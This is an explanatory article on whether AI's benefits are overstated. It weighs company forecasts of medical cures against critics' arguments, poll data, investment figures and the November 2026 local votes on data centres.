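# Are the benefits of AI overstated? The evidence, the harms and the public argument about AI hype

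## What it means to say that AI's benefits are overstated

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that do things people associate with human thought, such as writing, translating, recognising a face or forecasting whether a borrower will repay a loan. Companies and governments have spent heavily on these systems, especially since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and they expect large gains in health, science and income. People have long disputed whether the gains are as large and as near as AI companies claim, and whether they outweigh the harms. Critics of the companies use the term "AI hype" for claims about the technology that go beyond the evidence, and also for the attention and money that such claims attract.

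### The promises

One of the most detailed promises comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He expected this to bring prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness, a way to prevent Alzheimer's disease and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He also thought cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more.

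Amodei's five to ten years start when "powerful AI" exists, not in 2024. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that think at 10 to 100 times human speed and can work alone for days or weeks. He thought such a system could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and he called the whole exercise guesswork.

He bases his case for a tenfold speed-up on an estimate that roughly one major discovery a year, often a tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. He thinks a shortage of talented researchers holds these discoveries back more than a shortage of money does. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind CRISPR, for example, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. He argues that enough AI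 systems working as researchers would make such discoveries ten times as fast.

That argument is plausible for discoveries but weaker for cures. Amodei supports the cancer forecast by noting that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 64% to 87% over 50 to 100 years. That would be an enormous gain, but a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years, so AI would have to do more than fit 50 to 100 years of the current trend into a shorter period.

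In June 2025, Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, made a broader prediction in *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He wrote that scientists had told him AI already made them two or three times more productive. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expected the world to grow rich fast enough to consider policies that once looked out of reach.

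By late 2026, the promise of medical cures had become part of Anthropic's pitch to investors. In September, Amodei repeated the forecast that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, after Claude found a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). On 10 November, Anthropic began marketing its shares with a video in which Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", which he thought would take less than a decade (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). The shares began trading nine days later (McQue, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*).

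The spoken version goes further than the essay. In 2024 Amodei expected better treatment for heart disease but did not forecast that it would disappear. He thought existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse and that some rare cancers could persist. Anthropic's seven founders were also more careful in their letter to investors, writing of AI "potentially curing" such diseases. Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, answered that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, objected that cancer is more than one disease and called the forecast for mental illness a fantasy.

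### Four claims inside one word

A person who says that AI is overhyped may be disputing its capability, usefulness, return or net benefit. Capability is what a system can do when tested. Usefulness is whether it helps people with real work, where instructions are vague and mistakes have consequences. Return is whether that help repays the money spent on it. Net benefit is whether the total gains to everyone exceed the total harms, including those to people who never chose to use the system.

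An AI system can be capable and still help its users very little. *Beyond the AI hype*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), cites a study in which doctors diagnosed patients from written case reports. Doctors working alone reached 74% accuracy, doctors using GPT-4, a 2023 AI model, reached 76%, and GPT-4 alone reached 90%. CFG presents the study as evidence that AI's abilities are real, and it is. The study is equally good evidence that those abilities do not automatically pass to the people using the tool, though CFG does not draw that conclusion. Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's job, such as deciding what to ask the patient.

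An AI tool can also help but not be worth the work it requires. In *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a University of Michigan briefing for public bodies, Coyne (2026) advises them to count the staff time needed to install and supervise a tool, and to ask whether a simpler process without AI would do as well. That last question is easy to overlook, because a tool that improves on the old procedure may still be less effective than a better form.

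The return on AI also depends on who paid. Using figures from 2024 and early 2025, CFG put OpenAI's valuation at about 46 times its yearly revenue, compared with roughly 12 times for software companies in general. A customer may profit from ChatGPT while an investor who bought in at that valuation loses money.

A tool can save an organisation money without producing a net benefit, because it can harm the people it judges. Coyne lists discriminatory and mistaken results from automated predictions in hiring, lending, criminal justice, child welfare and health insurance. The saving appears in the buyer's accounts, but the harm from a wrongly refused loan falls on the applicant. Conversely, free chatbots may do their users more good than their makers ever earn back, so a bad investment does not prove a net harm.

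People arguing about hype often answer a claim about one of these things with evidence about another. In August 2026, Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of his industry was that it had not yet kept its big promises to the world (Constantin, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, 2026). He added that most people now find talk of curing cancer deceptive, and that the remedy was to cure it. He was conceding a point about benefit, not capability, so a critic who quotes the remark as proof that the systems do not work has misread it.

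### An example with invented numbers

A capable AI tool can be less useful than expected partly because it speeds up only some of a person's work. In an invented example, an office worker spends a fifth of an eight-hour day, or 96 minutes, drafting letters, and an AI tool doubles the speed of drafting. Drafting now takes 48 minutes, so the whole day's work takes 432 minutes instead of 480, and output per hour rises by about 11% (480 divided by 432 is about 1.11). A manager who had heard that the tool doubles productivity would be disappointed, even though it doubles drafting speed as its maker promised.

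Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, a tool that makes a task *s* times faster multiplies total output by 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), where *p* is the share of working time the task takes. If drafting takes one fifth of the day, even a tool that drafts instantly raises output by only 25%, because the rest of the work takes as long as before.

If the worker spends 24 minutes correcting the drafts, the day's work takes 456 minutes and the gain shrinks to about 5%. If every letter then waits for a manager who already signs as many as she can, the office sends no extra letters. Her signing is a bottleneck, a slower step that limits the gain from speeding up the others.

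The firm's financial gain can also vary even when the tool drafts equally well. Suppose the worker costs the firm $400 a day and the tool, with training and support, costs $25. Saving 48 minutes is worth $40, so the firm gains $15. Saving 24 minutes is worth $20, so the firm loses $5. If the letters queue at the manager's desk, the firm loses the whole $25 unless the worker finds something else to do. And if the letters refuse insurance claims, and the quick drafts refuse some valid ones, the firm could gain $15 a day while its policyholders lose far more.

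The calculation assumes that the tool speeds up only one task and that the rest of the job stays the same. Both assumptions can be wrong in ways that make the benefit larger. If the tool doubled the speed of four fifths of the day's work, output would rise by about 67%. An AI agent, a system that carries out many-step tasks with little supervision, might also do work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

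Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* reported pharmaceutical executives arguing in November 2026 that AI cannot bypass development, clinical trials and regulatory approval. Amodei's essay had anticipated this objection, listing limits that extra intelligence does not quickly remove, including the speed of biological processes in cells and animals, missing data, and laws. He forecast a tenfold speed-up and doubted a hundredfold one partly because experiments take time.

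But he disagrees with the executives about trials. He thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small effect. The mRNA COVID vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI will produce drugs with large effects, which neither the usual pace of approval nor one fast approval can show. His case looks weakest for prevention, because researchers testing whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's have to wait and see who develops it, unless they find an early biological sign that reliably stands in for the disease.

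A finished cure still has to reach people. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use by people and organisations, can stall even when the technology works. Amodei's examples are nuclear power and supersonic flight, which he thinks regulation or misplaced fear held back. He argues that medicines have a better record, because doctors and patients generally use them once they exist. Even so, he guesses that only about half of AI's health benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI.

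### One name for many technologies

Generative AI, such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text, images, code or other material. Predictive AI forecasts what will happen to a person or case, and organisations use the forecast to decide whom to interview or whose loan to refuse. Most of the failures on Coyne's list involve predictive AI, so they are not evidence about whether a chatbot can write a working program. Likewise, the success of AlphaFold, which works out the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024, is not evidence that a company's software can spot bad employees, as the company claims. Both products are called "AI", and Coyne complains that companies use the label more for marketing than for description.

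John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth, according to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026). The paper argues that much of the field's vocabulary has a narrow technical meaning and a broad everyday one. In technical papers, "reasoning" can mean that a program produces intermediate text before its answer, while an ordinary reader takes it to mean thinking. "Agent" is similarly ambiguous. A company can profit from the everyday meaning and fall back on the technical one when somebody objects, and the paper argues that this feeds hype whether or not anyone intends it.

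Their argument is a good reason to distrust the names given to a system's intermediate text, but it shows much less about how well the system works. A system that writes such text may get more answers right, and only testing can show whether it does.

### Exaggerated dangers

Hype can exaggerate AI's dangers as well as its benefits. A warning that AI may soon escape human control implies that AI will be very powerful, so the warning can impress investors even as it alarms other people. Some writers call criticism that repeats a technology's inflated claims "criti-hype". Coyne argues that talk of extreme outcomes, good or bad, distracts from smaller problems that AI causes now.

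In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) examines promises about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do any intellectual task that a person can. Ordinary hype tends to fade, as in the "hype cycle" of the consultancy Gartner, but he thinks these promises last longer because they concern a vague and distant future that nobody can check today. He calls this deep hype and includes existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something close to it, among its themes. Investors can use that risk to present a gamble as a duty to protect humanity.

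Amodei wrote in 2024 that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad its risks could be, and Anthropic has given investors both messages. PBS News' *Anthropic says risks for investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026) covers the company's October filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which lists risks including involvement in cyberattacks and the spread of dangerous misinformation. The list is poor evidence of hype, because US law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their risks.

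A forecast is not false just because nobody can check it yet. In early 2025, CFG complained that many dismissive arguments underestimate AI, and that its largest effects could come within years. A government can do harm by preparing for too little as well as by buying too much. Amodei's latest medical forecast at least has a deadline. He named four diseases and allowed less than a decade, which ends in November 2036.

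## How the public argument about AI hype developed, 2016 to 2026

The current argument over AI hype began with a real success in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. AlphaGo used deep learning, in which a program made of many layers of simple units learns from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Later that year Geoffrey Hinton, who had done much to develop the method, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously read scans better than radiologists within five years. Older researchers had heard such forecasts before the "AI winters" of the 1970s and late 1980s, when funding fell after earlier promises failed.

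Companies supplied much of the news about AI in these years. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles from six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% were about an industry product, announcement or piece of research. About a third of the sources cited came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. Such articles can still be accurate, but readers were often getting their information about AI from people who sold it.

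In November 2019 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave a lecture at MIT called *How to recognize AI snake oil*. The title, which refers to the fake medicines of nineteenth-century salesmen, gave the complaint its best-known name. Narayanan argued that much of what companies sold as AI "does not and cannot work". His main example was software that claimed to judge a job applicant's personality from a 30-second video, which he called an elaborate random number generator. He thought AI was improving quickly at recognising faces, speech and disease in scans, and more slowly at judgments such as spotting hate speech. He saw no real improvement in predicting how people's lives would go. In one contest, hundreds of researchers tried to use about 13,000 facts on each family to predict how children would fare, and the best models did hardly better than a simple formula that used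 four.

In his lecture, Narayanan blamed companies for using AlphaGo's success to gain credibility, and journalists for believing them. Narayanan and Kapoor recall in *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project* that people downloaded the slides tens of thousands of times, and that within two days Narayanan had 40 to 50 invitations to turn the talk into an article or a book. They think many people already suspected that some AI products were fake but lacked the authority to say so. People came to use the lecture as shorthand for doubt about AI in general, though it was sceptical only of predictions about people and barely discussed programs that write.

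### Parrots, ChatGPT and the pause letter

Criticism turned next to large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's team on AI ethics, published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with two colleagues in March 2021. They argued that these models use a great deal of energy and absorb prejudice from text that nobody has checked. They called a model a "parrot" because, in their view, it strings words together by probability without any reference to meaning, and readers supply the meaning themselves.

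Google had asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names, and she left the company in December 2020. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. The dispute brought the paper far more readers than most academic work gets, and it gave critics reason to doubt that companies would let their staff publish bad news about AI.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it drew an estimated 100 million visitors in January 2023. Until then, most people had met AI inside other products, such as a search engine or a bank's fraud check. ChatGPT let anyone test the claims about AI at home and see made-up facts in its answers. Narayanan and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor, who were then writing their book on AI snake oil, told VentureBeat that hype about generative AI had spiralled out of control.

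In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, including Elon Musk and the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, feared that companies were racing to build minds that nobody could understand or control.

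The letter cited the parrots paper in support, and the paper's four authors objected within days. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as marking machine-made images and text, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In their view, companies were already causing the harms that mattered by taking people's writing and pictures without consent, underpaying the workers who label data, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They argued that warnings about future superhuman minds drew attention away from what those companies were doing.

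Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the reply's claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who saw headlines about AI as a threat to humanity worried more about catastrophe afterwards, but no less about bias, false information or lost jobs. This counts against the claim for ordinary people, but doesn't show whether legislators, who have limited time, would neglect present harms.

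No large laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. But the exchange split the industry's critics into two camps that still distrust each other. One thought the companies were underrating the dangers of a very powerful technology, and the other thought claims about its power were part of the marketing.

### Doubts about the money, 2024 and 2025

By 2024 some of the doubt came from inside finance. In June Goldman Sachs published *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* Companies were expected to spend about a trillion dollars on data centres, chips and power over the following years, and Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, asked which trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. He argued that the early internet had replaced expensive ways of doing things with cheap ones, while generative AI was itself expensive. The economist Daron Acemoglu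 also expected small gains over ten years. The report also included forecasts from the bank's economists and technology analysts who expected the spending to pay off, but people often quoted its title without the question mark.

Critics then began to doubt whether the systems would keep improving. In November 2024 reporters wrote that new models from the leading laboratories were gaining less than expected from extra data and computing power. Altman answered on social media that "there is no wall". The laboratories were also finding another way to improve their models, by training them to work through a problem at length before answering.

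GPT-5 came out in August 2025 to disappointment. Altman had said that using it was like talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject, and users soon posted examples of simple mistakes. Many were angry that OpenAI had removed an older model they liked, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. About a week after the launch, Altman told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, though he still thought it was the most important development in a very long time.

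Disappointed users were judging GPT-5 against what Altman had promised. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measured its performance on software tasks instead. It estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 17 minutes, up from roughly an hour and a half for OpenAI's best model that April. That increase was in line with the trend of earlier years, so the muted reception is better evidence that Altman had promised too much than that progress had slowed.

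In December 2025, *MIT Technology Review* published a set of articles on what it called the "hype correction". Will Douglas Heaven, an editor there, wrote that the heads of the AI companies had made promises they could not keep, and that language models were not the route to human-level intelligence that their makers had advertised. He still called the technology remarkable, and asked readers to lower their expectations without dismissing it.

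### February 2026

The correction lasted about two months. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, a company that makes AI writing tools, published an essay that reportedly drew more than 80 million views. The version that *Fortune* ran, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), compared the moment to February 2020, when few people were taking the news of a virus seriously.

Shumer drew his evidence from his own work. He wrote that he would describe an app in plain English, leave the computer for four hours and come back to finished software, which the AI had tested by clicking through it as a user would. He thought lawyers, accountants, doctors and writers would have the same experience within one to five years, or sooner. In his view, the debate over whether AI was hitting a wall was over, and many doubters were judging it by free versions more than a year behind the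 paid ones.

Shumer was right to warn about old evidence, and the warning applies to much of the research that both sides still quote. His argument is weaker when he extends it from software to every other job done on a screen. A programmer can run a program and see at once if it works, but a lawyer may learn only years later, in court, that a clause was badly drafted. Shumer also designed the apps and judged the results himself, and he didn't report how many attempts failed.

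Chilson and Frazier (2026) replied in *Fortune* nine days later with *Something big is happening in AI*. They accepted that AI could finish long and complex tasks at record speed, but called the tone and other conclusions of Shumer's essay irresponsible. Paulo Carvao wrote in *Forbes* that the essay read at times like a sales pitch, since Shumer urged readers to pay $20 a month for the best models as a kind of insurance. Reporters at *The Guardian* recalled that he had once wrongly announced a model as the world's top open-source one. Shumer told CNBC that he wanted workers to start experimenting and had not meant to scare anyone. His account of his own working week may be true, but his commercial interest is a reason to look for independent measurements.

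On 22 February Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with the investor Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. Its preface called it "a scenario, not a prediction". The firm, which had made its name by picking AI stocks early, asked whether investors could lose money even if the optimists were right about the technology.

In the imagined crisis, AI agents become good enough to replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies dismiss staff and spend the savings on more AI, which makes further dismissals possible. The dismissed workers had been well paid, so shops lose their best customers and banks lose borrowers who had looked safe. Software firms fail to repay billions in loans because their clients use AI to write their own programs. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index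 of large American companies, has fallen by 38%. Output still grows on paper, but the income goes to the owners of computing power and hardly circulates. Citrini named this output "Ghost GDP".

American share prices fell the next day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Shares in IBM and the software firm Datadog fell, while those of the grocer Kroger and the bleach maker Clorox rose. According to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026), technologists and economists had been discussing such questions among themselves for some time, and the essay made a distant worry seem closer. Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) reported that Shah used the attention to call for a tax on windfall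 gains from AI.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied within days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Its strategist Frank Flight pointed out that advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year, and that the share of people who used generative AI daily at work was "unexpectedly stable". He expected adoption to start slowly, speed up and level off, as it had with earlier technologies. He also argued that replacing office workers on the scale Citrini described would need vastly more computing power, which would push up its price, and that companies would stop replacing people wherever AI cost more than the worker.

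His main objection was that Citrini's slump would require wages to collapse while the owners of capital spent almost nothing. If AI makes goods cheaper to produce, he argued, either prices fall and customers can buy more, or profits rise and those owners invest, spend or pay tax on them.

Lichtenberg overstates Flight's case by presenting it as a demolition. Job advertisements from early 2026 cannot refute a story about 2028. The argument about spending is stronger, but it concerns total income, not any particular worker's income. Paul Kedrosky, an investor and technology analyst, raised the "Engels' pause", a period of British industrialisation when output per person grew while wages stood still. A similar period could leave most workers no better off even without a crash, and Flight's reasoning does not rule that out.

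In 2024 Covello feared that AI would be too weak to earn back its cost. Some investors who sold shares in February 2026 feared that it would be strong enough to ruin other companies. Both doubted the benefits, but a better model would ease Covello's concern and add to the investors'.

### Mathematics, money and calls to slow down

Results in mathematics made it harder to argue that AI could not reason. They included a disproof in May of a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős and a proof in November of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the field's most famous problems. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had put superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, most of a decade away or more. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because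 of the pace of progress in mathematics.

Doubts about money returned nonetheless. In late October, The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) added up the future spending that five companies had promised. By then, Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. Investors could accept the proof and still worry about the cost of data centres. Enough investors remained hopeful for Anthropic to sell shares to the public in November.

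In September, some leaders of the companies that build the most advanced models called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Donald Trump rejected the idea, fearing that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The leaders' call partly reversed the roles of 2023, when outsiders had asked the companies for restraint.

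### What the polls asked

Americans mostly agreed with the call to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026. AP-NORC is a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Asked about the pace of AI development in the United States, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. "Too fast" was the choice of 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

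The wording of the answers seems to have had little effect on the main result. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that also let people answer "not sure". Sixteen percent chose that and only 2% said "too slowly", but 63% still thought AI was advancing too quickly.

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Max Roser of Our World in Data, a research publisher at Oxford, compared five American surveys from that year to see how much the wording affected the results. He used only surveys that recruit people at random, not polls that anyone can sign up for, and found more negative than positive answers in all five. In March, Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 adults, of whom 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% more good than harm. In June, Pew asked 3,488 adults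 whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Of these, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally.

Pew's results also show when opinion changed. Pew found 38% of respondents more concerned than excited in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, and 52% in August 2023. The figure was 50% in June 2025 and 52% a year later, a difference that could be chance (Pew Research Center, 2026). Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) likewise found a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023 and little change since. So the disappointment over GPT-5 and the alarms of February 2026 hardly changed general opinion, though Pew's June 2026 survey was too early to show any change in the autumn. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)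 found a rise in concern in September, but YouGov uses the kind of volunteer panel that Roser excluded.

Few of these questions measure whether people think AI is overhyped. Quinnipiac asked in September how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk, which is a generous reading because it takes little to be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen. Fearing a very powerful AI is also nearly the opposite of thinking it overhyped. A person who answers "more concerned" may expect AI to work well enough to take jobs, or to work so badly that it leads to bad decisions.

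People who worry about AI still use it. About a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day, yet more adults expect AI to affect them badly than well (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes the same pattern across countries. The polling company Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful, and called this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

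An Ipsos survey of 32 countries found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to feel nervous about it. Across all the countries, nearly equal shares of people were excited and nervous, and often the same people felt both. Among workers, 62% said AI had saved them time in the past year. Ipsos polls online, and its samples in poorer countries lean towards richer, better educated city dwellers, so some of the regional gap may come from who answered. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several surveys besides Ipsos', also finds that Southeast Asians are the most optimistic about AI and the most willing to trust their own governments to regulate it.

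### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs. They favoured limiting data centres in 40 of the votes (Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*), approving five full bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for certain developments, including data centres.

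Ohio held 21 of the votes on data centres and Illinois held seven. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and 71% of Ohioans in an October poll by Bowling Green State University favoured a temporary ban on building new ones (Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, noise and land, along with the benefits of jobs and tax revenue. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds worries about local control and how fast the centres are being built.

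None of these reasons depends on whether AI works. People who find chatbots useful can still oppose a data centre in their town, because they can use the chatbots wherever the computers are, while the noise and the strain on the grid affect those who live nearby. Such measures also tend to reach the ballot where people already object, so 40 out of 41 overstates the opposition in the country as a whole. The Ohio poll suggests that opposition is still widespread, at least in a state that already has more than 200 data centres.

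Data centres also became an issue in the Senate elections. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, made them central to his campaign in Ohio, called his Republican opponent Jon Husted "the face of data centers", and won. Democrats did well nationally that day, so we can't tell from his victory how many votes the issue changed. Politicians still appear to think it matters to voters. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, said that technology executives would need to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas they were about to receive (Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

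## The view that AI's promised benefits are mainly a sales pitch

Some of the AI industry's harshest critics object more to its promises than to its data centres. They think companies promise cures and wealth mainly to sell software, raise money and weaken workers, and that the promises serve these purposes whether or not they are kept. Emily Bender, who co-wrote the parrots paper, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who left Google for the research institute that Gebru founded, make the fullest case for this view in their book *The AI Con* (2025). Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, and Roger McNamee, an early investor in Google and Facebook, focus more on the money.

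### The argument of *The AI Con*

Bender and Hanna begin by arguing that "AI" is a marketing term for many separate kinds of automation, such as ranking job applicants, recommending videos, transcribing speech and generating text. They advise readers to ask what exactly a company is automating, and why. If an official announces that AI will detect welfare fraud, a more precise description might be that a program will compare each claimant with past cases. People can then ask who recorded those cases, how often the program flags honest people and whether anyone can appeal. The word "AI" discourages such questions because it suggests that the machine already has the answer.

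That suggestion is persuasive because people are used to fluent language coming from other people, so they imagine a mind behind a chatbot's text. Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had made the underlying argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable, and a clever octopus that taps it. The octopus knows nothing about life on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk, but when the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, it cannot help because it has never come across a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which connects words to things outside language and to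 what a speaker is trying to do.

The industry's vocabulary makes the mistake easier. LaCroix and colleagues coined the term "glosslighting" for exploiting a word's everyday and technical meanings at once. A chatbot produces a likely sequence of words whether the reference it gives is real or invented, but people say that it "hallucinated" an invented one, as if it normally perceived things and had misperceived this one. "Alignment" suggests harmony between a machine and human values, but engineers usually measure something much narrower, such as how well a system's answers match the preferences that people expressed in training.

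The impression that AI works independently also hides the people who make it work, including the writers, artists and data labellers whose treatment Bender and her co-authors on the parrots paper criticised in 2023. In January 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. Bender and Hanna think buyers would be less impressed, and might ask more about wages, if they saw this work.

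Employers can also use the promise of replacing workers with AI to devalue work. Bender and Hanna argue that automation rarely eliminates jobs and more often makes them worse, through surveillance, a faster pace and unpaid time spent correcting a machine. In one example from 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States decided to close its helpline soon after the staff voted to unionize, and planned to keep offering a chatbot called Tessa. It withdrew Tessa within weeks, after users reported that it had given them dieting advice. The association gave other reasons for closing the helpline, but the staff lost their jobs even though the chatbot could not do them.

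Managers can lay off workers because they believe AI can replace them, or pretend to believe it, even if it can't. In *Working 9 to Hype*, an August 2026 episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender and Hanna argued that chief executives who blame AI for layoffs draw attention away from job discrimination and the conversion of jobs into gig work. Matt Scherer, a guest on the podcast in June, makes a similar point in LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse*. He writes that some companies that claimed to have replaced workers with generative AI later quietly rehired them or gave the work to gig workers. These cases show that some employers were wrong or insincere about replacing workers, but not that most were.

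### The financial version

Zitron accepts more of the technology than Bender and Hanna do. In *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (August 2026), he calls large language models interesting and says they can usefully speed up small units of work. He objects to the cost, which he puts at more than a trillion dollars of investment, and to products that nobody can trust to get things right every time. He also blames the industry's pursuit of growth for making ordinary software worse. In his account, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon complicated their products for years, then added a supposedly magical tool that complicates them further.

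Zitron answers the complaint that he never uses AI by describing his own attempts. A chatbot took 30 minutes to help him fix an add-on for his son's copy of the game Minecraft. Another time, one installed a modification to the game but broke several things when he asked it to make the controller work. These attempts are a reasonable sample of what an impatient customer gets but a poor one of what the best systems can do over several hours. He gives no other reason for expecting the systems to do "the same thing, I guess" in a year. Zitron also has a commercial interest in the argument, as he writes that his newsletter, with nearly 115,000 subscribers, and his podcast are now his business. That doesn't make him wrong, any more than Shumer's AI company made Shumer wrong.

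Zitron's *AI Had Better Work Out* (October 2026) considers who would lose money if the investment failed. He calculated that nine companies tied to AI made up about 46.5% of the NASDAQ 100, an index of large companies on an American stock exchange. Shares accounted for 37.9% of American household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, the highest figure in a series that goes back to 2000. Many savers therefore own shares in these companies through a pension or an index fund, whether or not they use AI. He argues that their savings depend on companies spending more on AI, or earning more from it, every quarter.

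In a television interview quoted in The Felder Report's *The Big AI Con* (2025), McNamee compared the industry's pitch to the confidence trick in the film *The Sting*. He thought Altman and others had persuaded politicians, executives, journalists and investors to believe in AI without much thought about whether it would work. In *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* (2026), he adds that the companies talked about human extinction to make AI seem inevitable and to avoid blame for the harm it does. He asks why so few business customers appear to pay more for AI than it costs to provide. He also thinks large language models may be "the wrong horse", because they work by probability and will always make some errors. Before Anthropic sold shares, he warned that the sale would be a chance for existing investors to cash out. But early investors can do that after any company lists its shares,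 so the sale is weak evidence that they doubt AI.

Doctorow (2025), in *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, argues that established, profitable companies exaggerate AI's benefits because they already dominate their own markets and must show investors some new source of growth. McNamee argues that each large technology company needs a worldwide monopoly in AI to sustain its market value, and that they cannot all get one, as Wilkins reported in *Longtime Investor Warns the AI Industry Is Set to Collapse*. If they are right, a modest and accurate forecast would be of little use to such a company, because only a very large new market could justify its share price.

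### Where these critics disagree

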